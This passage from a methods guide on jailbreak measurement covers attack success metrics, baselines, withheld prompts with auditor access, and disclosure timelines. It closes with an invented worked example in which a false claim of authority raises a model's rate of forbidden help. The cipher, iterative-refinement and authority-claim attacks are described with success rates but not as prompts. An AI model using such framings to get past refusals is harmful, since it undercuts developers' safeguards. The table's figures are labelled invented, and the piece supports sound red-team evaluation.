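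Maple and colleagues found similar gaps in practice. An attack that repeatedly refines its prompt had a best ASR of 69% on Mistral 7B and a mean of 39.7% over nine settings, for a VSM of 0.425. 88% of requests succeeded with at least one of its three prompt templates. An attack that teaches the model a cipher had a best ASR of 81% and a mean of 15.9% over 36 settings, for a VSM of 0.803. Every request succeeded with the cipher attack under at least one setting.

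Neither metric measures pressure, because neither uses a baseline. The cipher attack's best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the model received the request in ordinary text. No setting that changed any letters exceeded 28%. The 81% may therefore reflect how readily Mistral answers these requests even without an attack, and only a test of the plain request could settle this. Union Coverage over 36 settings also gives each request 36 chances to succeed, so it needs the same control as ASR@36.

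VSM also depends on which settings the tester includes. It would be 0.19 instead of 0.80 over only the six settings that left the letters unchanged. Adding settings that nobody would expect to work raises VSM without changing the attack, so the figure is useful only next to a list of the settings and their separate rates. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing these rates. They also argue that the best setting's rate isn't enough, even if a real attacker would use that setting, because an attacker can use several and the best rate doesn't show how many more requests the others would add. Calculating that number requires the outcome for each request, which papers seldom publish.

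### Letting others check without publishing the attack

Publishing a complete record of a strong jailbreak would give readers a working attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, recommends against releasing exact prompts, reusable templates, automation code or detailed attack settings. Developers should learn the general mechanism of a failure but not the test prompts, partly so that they don't fix only those prompts. Testers should store the prompts, outputs, timestamps and scoring records securely and let authorized auditors examine them.

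Testers can still publish much of the data. They can give each request a number and publish its broad category and its count of successes under each condition. Anyone could then recalculate the rates, the odds ratio and its interval, and could calculate Union Coverage if the same table were published for every setting. Readers can't tell from these counts whether the requests were harmful or the judge's verdicts were correct, so at least one person outside the team should read a sample of the answers.

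*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how well models keep refusing over several turns of conversation, leaves out the successful prompts but offers them to researchers who ask. Its author didn't notify the developers, because the attacks used only well-known kinds of framing. That is defensible, although a developer might still want to know that a familiar attack works on a current model.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For open-weight models, it suggests trying to alert the provider or the platforms that host the model. It also favors releasing attack code in some cases, arguing that attackers will find time to rebuild an attack while defenders may not. This argument is more convincing for a weakness that a developer can fix than for a prompt that works on a model people have already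 downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies.

### A complete example

The measurement in this table is invented. It tests whether a false claim of professional authority makes a model more likely to help with forbidden requests. The intervals treat requests, not answers, as independent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target behavior | Specific help with a request that the developer's policy forbids; partial help does not count |
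| Input under study | The request after a false claim of authority, in the best of five wordings from a pilot on 30 other requests |
| Baseline input | The same request after a neutral sentence of equal length |
| Model and settings | Model M, version of October 1, 2026, tested on November 10; no system prompt, no reasoning, temperature 1.0, no top-k or top-p limit, at most 2,000 tokens |
| Requests | 100, drawn at random from 400 that policy specialists wrote before any testing |
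| Attempts | 10 per request under each condition, in random order in one session; no failed calls |
| Share of answers with the behavior | Baseline: 49 of 1,000, or 4.9% (2.4% to 7.4%); claim: 122 of 1,000, or 12.2% (7.9% to 16.5%) |
| Requests with at least one success in 10 | Baseline: 22 of 100; claim: 38 of 100 |
| Effect | 7.3 percentage points (4.3 to 10.3); Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio 4.2 (2.6 to 6.7) |
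| Judge | Model J with a public rubric. Human readers rejected 4 of the 49 baseline successes and 9 of the 122 others. In 300 random answers per condition that the judge had marked as failures, they found 2 missed successes for the baseline and 3 for the claim |
| Access | Counts for each request are public; auditors can see the prompts and answers; the developer received them 90 days before publication |

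The odds ratio between the two average rates is only 2.7, because averaging hides the differences between requests. Correcting for the judge's errors changes the rates to about 5.1% and 12.2%, so those errors are unlikely to explain the gap. However, 2 missed successes in 300 answers are compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.4%, which would put the baseline near 7%. A summary that stays within these data might read:

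> On this version of Model M, at a temperature of 1.0, one false claim of authority raised the rate of specific help with forbidden requests from 4.9% to 12.2%. For a given request, the claim multiplied the odds of such help by about 4.2 (95% interval 2.6 to 6.7). We chose this wording because it was the most effective of five, so other claims of authority may have weaker effects. We did not test other models, measure how often users make such claims, or check whether the answers would help anyone cause harm.
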